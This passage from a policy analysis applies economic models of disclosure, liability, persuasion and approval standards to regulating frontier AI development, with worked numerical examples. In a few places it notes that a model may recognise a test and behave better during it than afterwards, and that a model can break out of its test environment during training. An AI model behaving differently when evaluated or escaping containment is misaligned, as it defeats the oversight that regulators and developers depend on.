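Stricter enforcement of disclosure rules may not solve the problem. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, find that strict enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information, so some laxity can be better. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, finds that sellers disclose less often when the damages for withholding an estimate rise or when detection becomes more likely. In his model the damages go to the buyers, who have less to fear from a silent seller if they expect compensation. A fine paid to the state would probably not have that effect.

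A voluntary disclosure rule may be hard to maintain. Bar-Gill and Porat note that if a buyer can ask whether the seller investigated and got bad news, and the law requires a truthful answer, disclosure is mandatory in practice. A regulator that can question developers about dangerous research would be reluctant to give up that power.

Liability gives a developer its own reason to test. In the 100-project example, suppose permission is worth 1 to a developer, and the developer owes 3 in damages if its project turns out to be dangerous. Going ahead without a test is worth 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 on average. Testing first and dropping the project if it is dangerous is worth 0.8 on average, before the cost of the test. The developer would therefore pay up to 0.4 for the test, even under mandatory disclosure.

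Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules become equivalent under strict liability, which makes firms pay for all harm however careful they were, because fully compensated customers don't need to know the risk. Under negligence, firms pay only if they were careless, so careful firms pay nothing and the original problem returns. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* similarly finds that the choice between mandatory disclosure and reliance on liability depends on whether the firm faces substantial liability for consumers' harm. A developer does not face full liability for a disaster that would cost more than it owns.

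In these economic models, a product's risks fall on customers, who can refuse to buy it. Many of the people at risk from AI research are not customers, so developers lose fewer sales by staying silent, and more depends on what the regulator infers from their silence. Developers also test AI models for their own reasons, such as to find out whether the models work. A disclosure duty is most likely to discourage tests with little commercial use, which probably include tests for dangerous abilities that no customer wants.

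### Requiring the test, or refusing without one

Raising the approval standard restores the incentive to test. If the regulator in the 100-project example demands an 85% chance of safety, an untested project, which has an 80% chance of being safe, no longer qualifies. Developers then have to test to get approval, under either disclosure rule. If they all test, the 80 safe projects go ahead and the 20 dangerous ones do not.

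The higher standard is difficult to maintain because the regulator must refuse projects it would like to permit. An untested project with a 0.8 probability of gaining 3 and a 0.2 probability of losing 7 is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = 1 to society on average. A regulator that judges each application on its merits will approve it, and developers who foresee this will not test. The regulator must therefore be able to commit to a rule in advance and keep to it when it later becomes inconvenient.

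In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) study sellers who choose both the test and what to disclose. This problem is important when developers design tests to win approval. The paper shows that a higher certification standard can produce better information and reduce spending on tests. A standard can also be too high, as in the earlier example where even passing the test was not enough to meet a standard of 95%.

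In the example, combining a duty to test with a duty to disclose produces the same result without requiring the regulator to refuse good projects. But someone has to specify the test. Polinsky and Shavell give examples of how narrow such duties can be. US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and did not require them to test how long the brake cables lasted. Mattress makers had to test resistance to an open flame, but not whether the smoke was toxic.

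AI regulators would have more trouble writing the list of required tests, because new models fail in ways that existing tests miss. A developer under a disclosure duty still has a reason not to run tests that aren't on the list. The regulator can do some testing itself, but *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games* (Lichtig and Mass, 2024) shows that its choice of test affects what the other side discloses. The best test for the regulator is therefore not the most informative one, and it includes some randomness.

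### Hidden and repeated tests

In the cases so far, a developer has either one result or none, but real developers can run many tests and show only some of the results. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) studies a biased researcher whose results are verifiable but whose effort nobody else can see. The researcher does more research than if the effort were visible, and discloses all the results.

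The earlier test, which passes 90% of safe runs and 30% of dangerous ones, shows why. Suppose the regulator is initially 80% confident that a run is safe, requires 90% to approve it, and believes that developers in this position run three tests. If a developer ran only two tests and passed both, confidence should rise to 97%. But the regulator assumes that the developer is hiding a failed third test, which lowers the figure to 84%, and refuses approval. The developer therefore has to run the third test and show the result. Secrecy hurts the developer, which would save the expense of that test if it could prove it had run only two. Henry finds that a duty to disclose results can reduce welfare, because society may gain from the extra research. He also identifies cases in which the researcher does withhold evidence, which make such a duty more attractive.

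Henry's researcher decides in advance how much research to do. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) instead studied a sender who pays for one test after another in private and then chooses which results to show. A developer could keep testing until it has enough passes, so the evidence is convincing only if repeated testing is expensive. Suppose, to simplify, that a developer already knows whether its run is safe, and that permission is worth as much as 10 tests cost. If the regulator demands one pass, a developer with a dangerous run will keep testing until it gets one, because that takes only about 3.3 tests on average. If the regulator demands four passes, that developer would need about 13 tests and gives up, while a developer with a safe run needs fewer than five.

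For frontier AI, permission may be worth thousands of times what a standard test costs. The regulator would then have to require an enormous number of passes or be able to see how many attempts the developer made. The regulator may also learn very little from repeating the same test on the same model, because the results are not independent.

Senders might also make up for hidden testing by choosing more informative tests. Herresthal (2022) reports in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* that Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) found that a sender who can choose how informative each test is runs only one. That test is more informative when testing is hidden, because the sender must convince the audience that it would not have tried again after a failure.

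In Arieli and Stewart (2026), *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, a stricter test leaves the audience no better off. Half of all products are good, and the audience adopts a product if it is at least 75% likely to be good. A sender known to run only one test would choose one that passes every good product and a third of bad ones. If the sender may be able to run more than one test, and can run two on average, it chooses a test that passes a fifth of bad products. It repeats this test as often as it can and shows its best result. A third of bad products still get a pass, so the audience, which accounts for the repetition, still considers a passing product 75% likely to be good.

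Herresthal's own model can be used to defend secrecy. Suppose 100 AI models are already in internal use, 80 of them are safe, and a regulator halts any model less than 70% likely to be safe. A further free test would prove 60 of the safe models safe and 10 of the dangerous ones dangerous. The other 30, including 20 safe ones, would get an inconclusive result. Each of these would be only 67% likely to be safe, so the regulator would halt them all.

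Suppose developers gain 1 from each safe model they keep using and lose 2/3 from each dangerous one. If the regulator sees every result, testing leaves 60 safe models in use, and developers gain 60. Without testing, all 100 models stay in use and developers gain 67, so they do not test. If they can test in secret, they withdraw the 10 models they find dangerous and say nothing about the rest, which gives them 73. The regulator infers that 80 of the remaining 90 models are safe and lets developers keep using all 90. By the earlier measure of 3 for a safe project and −7 for a dangerous one, society gets 170, compared with 100 without testing.

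When the conflict of interest is smaller, secrecy leaves society worse off. Developers who lose 1.5 from a dangerous model would run the test even if the regulator could see the results. Society would then get 180 from open testing but only 170 from secret testing, because under secrecy the regulator would not know which results were inconclusive. Herresthal also considers a regulator that sees the results only some of the time. With the original developers, the regulator can inspect at most half the cases without discouraging the test, and doing so raises society's result to 175.

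The benefit of secrecy disappears if developers lose nothing from a dangerous model, because they then have no reason to test or withdraw it. Herresthal's case for secrecy therefore depends on developers being willing to stop when they find clear evidence of danger. The regulator has to judge how far developers' interests differ from its own, which developers also know better than it does.

### Who receives the information

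A duty to disclose can require a confidential report to the regulator or publication, which rivals can also read. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines how rivals use such information. In its model, two states race to build a dangerous technology. Each starts with some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety, and the winner's safety is the probability that it avoids a disaster affecting both states.

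The chance of winning depends on the two performance levels, *k*₁ and *k*₂:

P(state 1 wins) = e^(*mk*₁) ÷ (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Emery-Xu and colleagues call *m* the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 88% when it is 20. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, the state gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing.

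Learning a rival's capability can reduce the danger or increase it, depending on the size of the gap between them. If the gap is wide, the leader can be careful and still stay ahead, and the laggard has little to gain from reducing safety. If the gap is narrow, both reduce safety to get ahead. At an enmity of 0.9 and extreme decisiveness, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1. The leader can therefore be completely safe with a lead of 0.9, while the chance of disaster is 90% with a lead of 0.09.

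When each state knows only its own capability, the stronger ones choose more safety because they are probably ahead, and most of the danger comes from weak states that happen to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge in less decisive races and more dangerous in highly decisive ones. In their main numerical case, the switch comes when *m*, the measure of decisiveness, is 6. They expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which research will succeed, and more decisive as the goal gets close.

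Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without proof, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure of the Soviet position might have prevented that race. Sputnik's launch, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it led the United States to speed up its own satellite programme. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since nobody has measured how decisive either race was.

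AI developers are companies, and there are more than two of them. They can also do damage without winning, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to the case where the loser's safety matters too, and find that both sides then invest less in safety because each bears more of the risk from the other's choices. They take what each side knows as given, so they do not examine whether a developer would disclose voluntarily, and their model has no regulator.

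Even so, their result suggests a reason to keep some reports confidential. If two developers are close and a small lead would be worth a great deal, publishing the abilities of one developer's unreleased model could push the other to cut its safety work. With a confidential report, the regulator would learn about the danger, but the rival would not learn how close the race is. The developer would also have less to lose by disclosing, which allows unraveling to go further. But independent researchers cannot check a confidential report, and a regulator short of experts may need their help. California's reporting law uses both public and confidential reports.

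Developers could publish their test methods and safety procedures while reporting the abilities of unreleased models only to the regulator. But safety and ability are hard to report separately in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where an account of the safety failure also reveals how well the model can hack. Reports from every developer would also show the regulator how far apart their models were. If it published the gap only when it was wide, to discourage developers who were behind from taking risks, they would soon infer from its silence that the race was close. To prevent this, the regulator would have to commit to withholding the gap even when publishing it would help.

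## Persuasion: approval standards when the developer runs the tests

A regulator can see every test result and still learn little if the developer chose the test. Economists study this problem with persuasion models, in which one party chooses which tests to run to influence another party's decision. The best-known model is in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), which uses the example of a prosecutor designing an investigation to convince a judge. The same numerical example applies equally well to a developer choosing a safety test.

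Suppose 30 of 100 proposed projects are safe, but neither the developers nor the regulator know which. A safe project benefits society by 1 unit and a dangerous one harms it by 1 unit, so the regulator's approval standard is a 50% probability of safety. Without a test, each project has only a 30% chance of being safe, so the regulator refuses them all. Developers want approval whether or not their projects are safe. They can choose any test but must report the result.

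A perfect test would win approval for only the 30 safe projects. The developers do better with a test that passes those 30 and also 30 of the 70 dangerous ones. Each project that passes is then 50% likely to be safe, so the regulator approves all 60. The regulator makes no mistake in its reasoning, since it knows how the test works and who designed it.

Under this test, a project that fails is certain to be dangerous, because failing a safe project would waste an approval. A project that passes only just meets the standard, because otherwise the developers could let a few more dangerous projects through. As long as the initial probability is below the standard, the developers' best test therefore gives:

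P(approval) = P(safe) ÷ approval standard

| Approval standard | Dangerous projects that pass | Projects approved | Dangerous share of approved projects | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 60 | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 10 | 40 | 25% | 20 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 33.3 | 10% | 26.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 30 | 0% | 30 |

At a standard of 50%, society gains nothing from the testing, since it would do equally well if the regulator refused every project. A standard of 90% reduces the approval rate to 33% and leaves one approved project in ten dangerous. A stricter regulator approves fewer projects but gets a more informative test. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that aligning the two sides' preferences more closely can reduce the information they exchange, because a sympathetic audience needs less convincing.

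As with a refusal to approve untested projects, the higher standard works only if the regulator can commit to it. If the regulator announces that projects must be 90% likely to be safe but would still approve any project with a positive expected value, developers will design a test that leaves a passing project just 51% likely to be safe. A statute could bind the regulator, and so could knowing that giving way once would weaken every later test. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver (here, the regulator) who could fully commit could demand certainty and get a perfect test. No real safety test provides certainty, so an AI regulator that demanded it would refuse every project.

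The model assumes that tests are free and that the developer cannot hide the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the second assumption with the example of clinical trials, which researchers must register before they enrol any patients. They also show that the outcome is the same if the developer can withhold results, provided the regulator knows which test it ran. That condition fails if the developer secretly repeats tests. Even then, no form of communication could raise this regulator's approval rate above 60%.

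### When evidence takes time and money

Real testing is expensive, and a developer can stop when the results look bad. In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald solved the problem of when to stop testing for the case where one person both pays for the tests and decides on approval. That person should keep testing while the probability of success lies between two limits, approve if it reaches the upper limit, and give up if it falls to the lower one.

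*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) divides Wald's problem between two parties. The developer pays for the tests and gains the same amount from approval whether or not the project is safe. The regulator decides whether to approve the project and cares about safety. Both see every result as it arrives, and both prefer to receive benefits sooner. The benchmark is what Wald's single decision-maker would do if they received both sides' gains and losses.

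Suppose a project starts with a 50% chance of being safe. Each test passes 75% of safe projects and 25% of dangerous ones, so a pass triples the odds of safety and a failure divides them by three. The probability of safety therefore moves one step at a time, up or down, through the values 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 96%. Approval is worth 1 to the developer. To the regulator it is worth 1 if the project is safe and −3 if it is dangerous, so the regulator breaks even when the probability of safety is 75%. Each test costs the developer 0.06, and the delay reduces the value of everything that follows by 10%.

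| Who decides | Approval at | Developer gives up at | Chance of approval | Regulator's payoff | Developer's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's single decision-maker | 75% | 10% | 62% | – | – | 0.43 |
| Developer has authority | 75% | 10% | 62% | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Regulator commits to a standard | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Regulator cannot commit | 96% | 25% | 35% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

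(Payoffs are averages before testing starts, and rounding affects the last row.)

When the developer has authority, it can apply only once, and the regulator must approve or reject on the evidence so far. The developer applies as soon as that evidence makes the regulator indifferent between approving and rejecting. If testing were free and caused no delay, the result would be the same as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

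A regulator that can refuse and ask for more evidence will do so, because it doesn't pay for the tests. In the example, it approves only once the probability that the project is safe reaches 96%. The developer foresees the expense and gives up after a single net failure, so the regulator loses many projects that further testing would have shown to be safe. If the regulator can commit, it promises to approve at 90%, and the developer gives up only if the probability falls to 10%. Both sides are better off, and Henry and Ottaviani prove that this is true in general. The promise needs to be binding because, once a project reaches 90%, the regulator would prefer to wait for another test at the developer's expense.

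Committing to an approval standard keeps the regulator from being too lenient or too strict later. The standard has to be stricter than the regulator's own break-even point, or the regulator gains nothing from the tests, but more lenient than the regulator would like once the developer has started paying for them.

In the example, leaving authority with the developer does as well as Wald's single decision-maker, but that result depends on the costs of testing and delay. If both were zero, developer authority would produce a total of 0.67, while a regulator committed to near-certainty would produce almost 1. Henry and Ottaviani find that developer authority gives the higher total if testing is expensive enough, or at any testing cost if delay is expensive enough. One reason is that a developer paying for tests always gives up too early from society's point of view, and a high standard makes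 it give up even earlier. The other is that the regulator ignores the developer's costs and profits, so it requires more evidence than they justify.

This gives only limited support to self-regulation. The regulator keeps its veto and still refuses any project with less than a 75% chance of being safe. A quarter of the approved projects are dangerous, and all the net gain goes to the developer. A government that gave less weight to company profits than to public safety would prefer the committed regulator, under which the public gains 0.22 instead of nothing. For frontier AI, most tests cost little compared with the value of approval, so the argument would have to rest on delay. A company in a race loses a lot from delay, but much of what it loses goes to its rivals, so society doesn't lose it.

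Henry and Ottaviani illustrate the three arrangements with US drug law. Before 1938 companies decided when to sell a drug, and doctors could only accept or reject it. A law passed that year led to the drug regulator, the FDA, gaining the power to demand more evidence, and amendments in 1962 let it set standards in advance. Approval in their model is final, whereas *Regulation with Experimentation* (2022) adds withdrawal and liability.

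### What an application reveals

In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the developer starts out knowing no more than the regulator. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) studies a firm that is better informed from the start and can run public experiments before it applies. The regulator then learns from the firm's decision to apply as well as from the results.

Suppose each developer has private evidence equivalent to six earlier trials. A quarter of developers are confident, with two successes in the six, and the rest are doubtful, with one. The regulator wants an expected success rate of at least 35%. One public success brings a confident developer to three out of seven, or 43%, which is enough. It brings a doubtful developer only to two out of seven, or 29%, so that developer needs a second success to qualify.

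The regulator sees an application after one success and cannot tell whether a confident or a doubtful developer sent it. If it approved all such applications, every doubtful developer with one success would apply too, and the average would be 34%, just below the standard. If it refused them all, it would lose the good projects of confident developers. In Carpenter and Ting's model, it approves some and refuses others at random. Because they risk refusal, some doubtful developers run another test first, which raises the quality of the early applications. But the regulator still approves some projects it would have refused with full information, and refuses some it would have approved.

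Firms' testing costs affect who benefits from these errors. Carpenter and Ting find that when testing is brief, wrongful approvals are more likely for large firms, whose experiments cost them less, and wrongful refusals are concentrated among small firms. After long testing the pattern reverses, because a small firm that has paid for many experiments must have had good reason to continue, which makes its application more credible. Frontier developers all have large budgets, so a regulator could infer little from their willingness to pay for a safety test, but it might learn more from their willingness to delay a valuable model.

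### Standards that change with the results

When bad results bring a developer close to giving up, the regulator may prefer to lower the approval standard a little rather than lose the project, but a fixed standard prevents this. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, works out the best rule for a regulator that can adjust its standard.

The standard starts at a fixed level. If the evidence falls so far that the developer would otherwise quit, the regulator lowers the standard just enough to keep the developer testing. The standard stays at its new level if results improve, and falls again only if the evidence reaches a new low. If the evidence falls below some point, further concessions are not worthwhile, and the regulator lets the developer quit.

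On the ladder in the earlier example, a regulator could start with a standard of 96% and cut it to 90% if the probability of safety ever fell to 25%. The developer would quit at that point under a fixed standard of 96%, but continues after the cut. The regulator's average payoff rises to 0.24, from 0.22 under the best fixed standard, but the total payoff falls from 0.42 to 0.34 because the developer must test more to meet the stricter initial standard. Henry and Ottaviani similarly find that flexible standards do not overturn their case for developer authority when testing is expensive.

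McClellan's rule implies that projects approved after a long struggle are more likely to be mistakes than those approved quickly. In the example, 4% of the projects that never fell to 25% are dangerous when the regulator approves them, compared with 10% of those that did. Drug regulation is similar in that companies can run another trial after a failed one and still win approval. In 2018 the FDA proposed easier criteria for Alzheimer's trials after a series of failures had discouraged companies from investing.

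The best rule changes if the developer has private information. The regulator wants to offer a lower standard to developers who have good reason to be confident, but then every developer would claim to be confident. McClellan's solution is a fast track that gives developers who claim confidence a lower standard at first, with a penalty if their results fall below a set point: they leave the fast track and the standard rises sharply. Suppose a confident developer thinks its project is 80% likely to be safe and a doubtful one thinks 40%. With the test from the ladder example, the confident developer expects a 35% chance of failing the first round and the doubtful one expects 55%, so the doubtful developer has more to fear from the penalty.

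The regulator must be able to commit to this scheme, because the jump sometimes hurts a good project and the regulator would then prefer to waive it. McClellan finds that when developers have no private information, the falling standard can remain in place even if the regulator cannot commit. He also finds that expensive testing, which otherwise only discourages developers, can help a regulator tell confident developers from doubtful ones, which is a reason to make developers pay for their own evaluations.

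For AI, a fast track is easier to defend than an approval standard that drops after bad results. Under a fast track, a developer might get quick permission for a series of training runs and lose it after a containment failure. A regulator that lowers the standard after a failure assumes that the next test will provide new evidence. If the developer has adjusted the model to pass that test, the regulator would be lowering the standard and learning little.

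### Choosing a standard without knowing the odds

All these rules require the regulator to know the initial probability of safety. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, considers a regulator that has no such estimate and expects critics to judge it once the truth is known, so it minimises the worst criticism it could face. Suppose approving a dangerous project in full would be a mistake of size 9 and refusing a safe one a mistake of size 1. If the regulator can approve a project for part of the market, it should choose 10%, which limits the mistake to 0.9 whether the project is dangerous or safe.

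This might explain why regulators limit or delay products even when they are not waiting for new information. It also resembles a restricted release of an AI model to a few customers. But the calculation assumes that damage grows in proportion to the extent of approval, and a model that breaks out of its test environment can do great damage without any customers.

Regulators can also set a standard that deters developers from applying with projects they know are bad. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the evidence required should then depend on the applicant's potential profit. In the paper's example, a drug trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to earn 5% of that, or $5 million, which is less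 than the trial costs. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to earn $50 million and runs the trial. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective. Reducing the rate of false approvals to 0.5% makes trials of ineffective drugs unprofitable again.

The general condition is:

highest acceptable rate of false approvals = cost of applying ÷ profit from approval

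Suppose an AI evaluation costs $10 million and permission to release a model is worth $10 billion. The regulator can tolerate a false approval rate of at most 0.1%. The safety test in the report's first example passed 30% of dangerous runs, so a developer would need six independent passes in a row to meet this limit. A safe run, which passes each test 90% of the time, would pass all six only 53% of the time. An application fee that raised the total cost to $100 million would raise the limit to 1%. Four passes in a row would then be enough, and 66% of safe runs would achieve them.

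Bates and colleagues also propose replacing the yes-or-no decision with a limit on profit that rises with the evidence. With the same test and a cost of $10 million, one pass could entitle the developer to up to $33 million, and six passes in a row to up to about $13.7 billion. A developer that knew its model was dangerous would only break even on average at each level. The regulator doesn't need to know how many applicants have dangerous models, and Bates and colleagues show that the scheme gives the best guaranteed outcome under the worst possible mix of applicants.

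The formula leaves out the potential harm because developers with bad products are supposed to be deterred from applying. That works only if they know their products are bad. AI developers are often unsure, and a company that thinks its model has a reasonable chance of being safe may apply under any of these rules. The cost of applying also deters a developer only if the developer would not have spent the money anyway. A company that runs an evaluation for its own purposes pays nothing extra to submit the result. The limit on false approvals is therefore a minimum requirement for AI, and the regulator must still decide how much risk to accept from developers who don't know whether their models are safe.

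### Which rules outside tests can enforce

A regulator may have to judge a model only by its answers, without seeing its weights or training. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* examines which requirements can work under these conditions. The goal is a rule under which every provider that breaks the requirement expects to lose money by entering the market and every provider that meets it expects to gain.

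Such a rule exists only if every random mixture of failing models also fails and the set of failing models includes its boundary cases. Suppose a regulator requires a model to refuse at least 70% of dangerous requests about chemistry and at least 70% of those about hacking. One model refuses 95% of the chemistry requests and 55% of the hacking requests, and another refuses 55% and 95%, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of the two with equal probability refuses 75% in both subjects and passes, although it has improved neither model. If the regulator tries to ban such mixtures, it must also reject a single model that refuses 75% in both subjects, because it can't tell the two apart from outside.

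The mixture might be acceptable if the requirement concerns average performance, as it does for many consumer products. It is worse for security, because an attacker can repeat a request until it reaches the weaker model. Checklists of separate criteria usually have this flaw, even if each criterion is enforceable on its own.

A regulator can avoid the problem by setting a standard for a weighted average. Both models and their mixture have an average refusal rate of 75%, so all three would fail a standard of at least 80%. But a model that refuses 100% of chemistry requests and only 62% of hacking requests would pass. Alternatively, the regulator can reject everything that resembles a mixture of failing models, but this would also keep out some models that meet the requirement.

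*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* also tests its rules on small image classifiers that tell land birds from waterbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so an ordinary model learned to rely on the background. Under a licence whose value grew with the evidence, a model trained to avoid this shortcut reached the maximum value of 250, while the ordinary model never recovered its entry fee of 15. This shows the method can work when the regulator knows which fault to look for. But frontier models have faults that nobody has specified, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

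### When there is only a plan to judge

A developer seeking approval for research may have almost nothing to submit. If no test is possible, the regulator can only apply its default decision. In the opening example, it would refuse all 100 projects, including the 30 safe ones.

Results from earlier or smaller models may help, but only if they predict what the next model will do. In the earlier example of 100 training runs, a pass raised the probability of safety from 80% to 92%, enough to meet a 90% standard. Suppose the best test available at the planning stage is weaker, passing 60% of plans that would turn out safe and 50% of those that would turn out dangerous. A pass then raises the probability to only 83%, so the regulator refuses every plan unless it lowers its standard or finds better evidence.

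Drug regulators face a milder version of this problem. US companies need permission before they test a new drug on people, and must first submit results from animals or from trials abroad. Henry and Ottaviani report that the FDA received 1,410 such applications in 2013, put 8.9% of them on hold, and later authorised about half of those held. In their model, a regulator that counts the cost of research should block it when the initial probability of success is too low to justify that cost, but a regulator that bears none of the cost never wants to block research, because more evidence can only help it.

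Drug trials mainly require money and patients' participation. AI research can also endanger outsiders, and the regulator should count that danger when deciding whether more evidence is worth gathering. In the ladder example, it should refuse to let testing start if each round exposes the public to an expected loss of more than 0.39. But the regulator would have to estimate that loss from a plan.

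Approving a project in stages would let the regulator collect evidence before deciding on the whole project. It could approve a small training run, examine the resulting model and then decide on a larger one. It would have to commit to the standard for each stage in advance. Even then, some dangerous abilities may appear only in the larger run, after the smaller model has passed every test.

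## Models of when to intervene: before research, at release or after harm

A regulator that waits until release can examine a finished model, but it cannot undo harm from training or internal use. How much this matters depends on how much of the harm comes early. As an illustration, suppose a project is dangerous with probability 0.1. A safe project yields society 1, a dangerous one costs it 20, and a share *r* of that damage strikes before release. A free and perfect check at release would stop every dangerous project, leaving only the early damage:

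Value of a release check = 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20*r* = 0.9 − 2*r*

Banning the research yields nothing, so the release check is better only if *r* is below 0.45.

| Share of damage before release | No rule | Release check | Research ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.45 | −1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −1.1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The share of damage that must occur before release for the ban to be better than the release check depends on the size of the possible loss. If a dangerous project causes a loss of 200, the ban is better once 4.5% of the damage occurs before release. If the loss is 5, the release check is better even if all the damage occurs before release.

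A regulator could also screen research plans with the previous section's weak test, which passed 60% of safe plans and 50% of dangerous ones. Combining this test with the perfect check at release gives a value of 0.54 − *r*. This beats both a ban and a release check alone if *r* is between 0.36 and 0.54, but by at most 0.09. Better containment can be worth more. If 60% of the damage would come early and stronger security halved that share, research followed by a release check would be worth 0.3, so society should accept security costs up to that amount.

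Nobody has measured *r* for frontier AI, and it probably differs from one danger to another. Customers can misuse a model only after they get access to it, while a model can break out of a test environment during training.

### Rules and the incentive to innovate

The illustration assumes the project will go ahead, but a developer that expects a refusal may invest less or never start. Immordino, Pagano and Polo (2011) compared no regulation, authorisation and penalties when rules affect the incentive to innovate. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, summarise the result: no regulation is best for low-risk products, fines should rise for dangerous ones, and strict authorisation is best when harm is likely and the law limits fines. The model assumes that if the investment succeeds, the product's harm is revealed once the product is on the market.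 Because higher investment makes success more likely, a rule that discourages investment also makes society less likely to learn about the harm.

A harmful product might not justify an approval rule, because the rule can also discourage research. Suppose a developer can choose any chance of success *x* by spending *x*², and earns 1 from any product it sells. A safe product is worth 3 to society, including the developer's 1, and one success in ten is harmful. With no rule, the developer's best choice is 50%. If a regulator will block harmful products, the developer expects to earn only 0.9 from a success, so it chooses 45%.

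| Society's loss from a harmful product | Value with no rule | Value with release approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1.01 |

When the potential harm is small, requiring approval hurts society more by reducing innovation than it helps by preventing harm. Approval becomes the better rule once the loss from a harmful product exceeds 1.75 in the model. A fine larger than the developer's profit would work equally well, because the developer would then choose not to release harmful products. If the law caps the fine below that profit, the developer sells the product and pays the fine, and only approval can prevent the sale.

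The argument for leniency assumes that people other than the developer get most of the benefit from innovation. If a safe product were worth only 1 to society and the developer received all of it, requiring approval would be better however small the harm. AI models may benefit many people who don't pay for them, but developers racing for the same market may invest more than is best for society.

Rules can have large effects on innovation in practice. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. The drop doesn't show whether society was worse off, since some of the implants that were never developed might have been harmful.

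### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

*Regulation with Experimentation*, which Henry and Ottaviani wrote with Marco Loseto, extends their model of testing so that learning continues after release. A firm pays for tests whose results everyone can see, then either gives up or introduces the product. Use of the product provides further evidence, possibly at a different speed from testing, until someone withdraws it. The firm earns the same steady profit whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would skip the tests, sell immediately and never withdraw the product.

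Suppose a good product is worth 3 a year to society, of which the firm gets 1. A bad product also earns the firm 1 but does 7 a year of harm to other people, so society loses 6. Ignoring what further use would teach, society should keep the product if it is at least 67% likely to be good. A firm that must pay for all the harm gains 1 from a good product and loses 6 from a bad one, so it keeps the product only if it is at least 86% likely to be good. Full liability therefore makes the firm too cautious. It would give the right incentives if the firm received the whole benefit of a good product.

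Reducing the damages from 7 a year to 3 restores the 67% standard, because the firm then loses 2 from a bad product. But the firm's gains and losses are now only a third of society's, while it still pays for all the tests. It has too little reason to test, so it abandons doubtful projects too soon and introduces promising ones too early.

Alternatively, the regulator could order withdrawal at the same 67% standard. The firm would lose future sales but pay no damages, which makes testing more attractive. If tests are cheap, the firm would also release the product later than under liability. When the evidence is stronger at release, it usually takes longer to fall to the withdrawal standard, so waiting lets the firm sell for longer.

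The best combination of approval standards, withdrawal standards and liability depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If that benefit is small, a firm that faces approval and withdrawal rules will spend too much on testing poor projects, because it wouldn't bear the loss from a bad product. The regulator should then set both standards at the levels best for society and use liability to discourage the extra testing. If the benefit to others is large, the firm tests too little, and *Regulation with Experimentation* recommends lower standards and no liability.

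In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that approval protected makers of certain medical devices from lawsuits, and in 2009 it ruled that approval did not protect drug makers. The model supports such protection only where good products bring large benefits to others.

In the model, tests cost the firm money but endanger nobody, which leaves out an important risk of AI research. If training and testing can harm outsiders, developers that don't pay for that harm will do too much of both. That would be a reason to hold them liable for accidents during research, even if approval protected them from lawsuits over a released AI system. The model also assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm, which isn't true of an AI system whose weights are public.

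### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

A developer that believes its AI system is safe will not expect to pay damages. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study this problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, using a two-period model. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but it also exposes society to more harm. In the second period, the system is either released to everyone or withdrawn. Only the developer knows how harmful it believes the system to be, and no developer is more worried than the regulator.

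For example, suppose the system is worth 1 per user in each period, and the regulator sees a 10% chance that it does 20 worth of harm per user. The expected harm is 2, so general release loses 1 per user in the first period. Suppose also that a test on a share *m* of the population reveals the truth with probability √*m*, and that the regulator permits general release only if the test shows the system is safe. Per member of the population, the test is worth

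0.9√*m* − *m*,

which is highest, at about 0.20, when the developer tests on 20% of the population. Releasing the system to everyone at once and withdrawing it if it proved harmful would lose 0.1.

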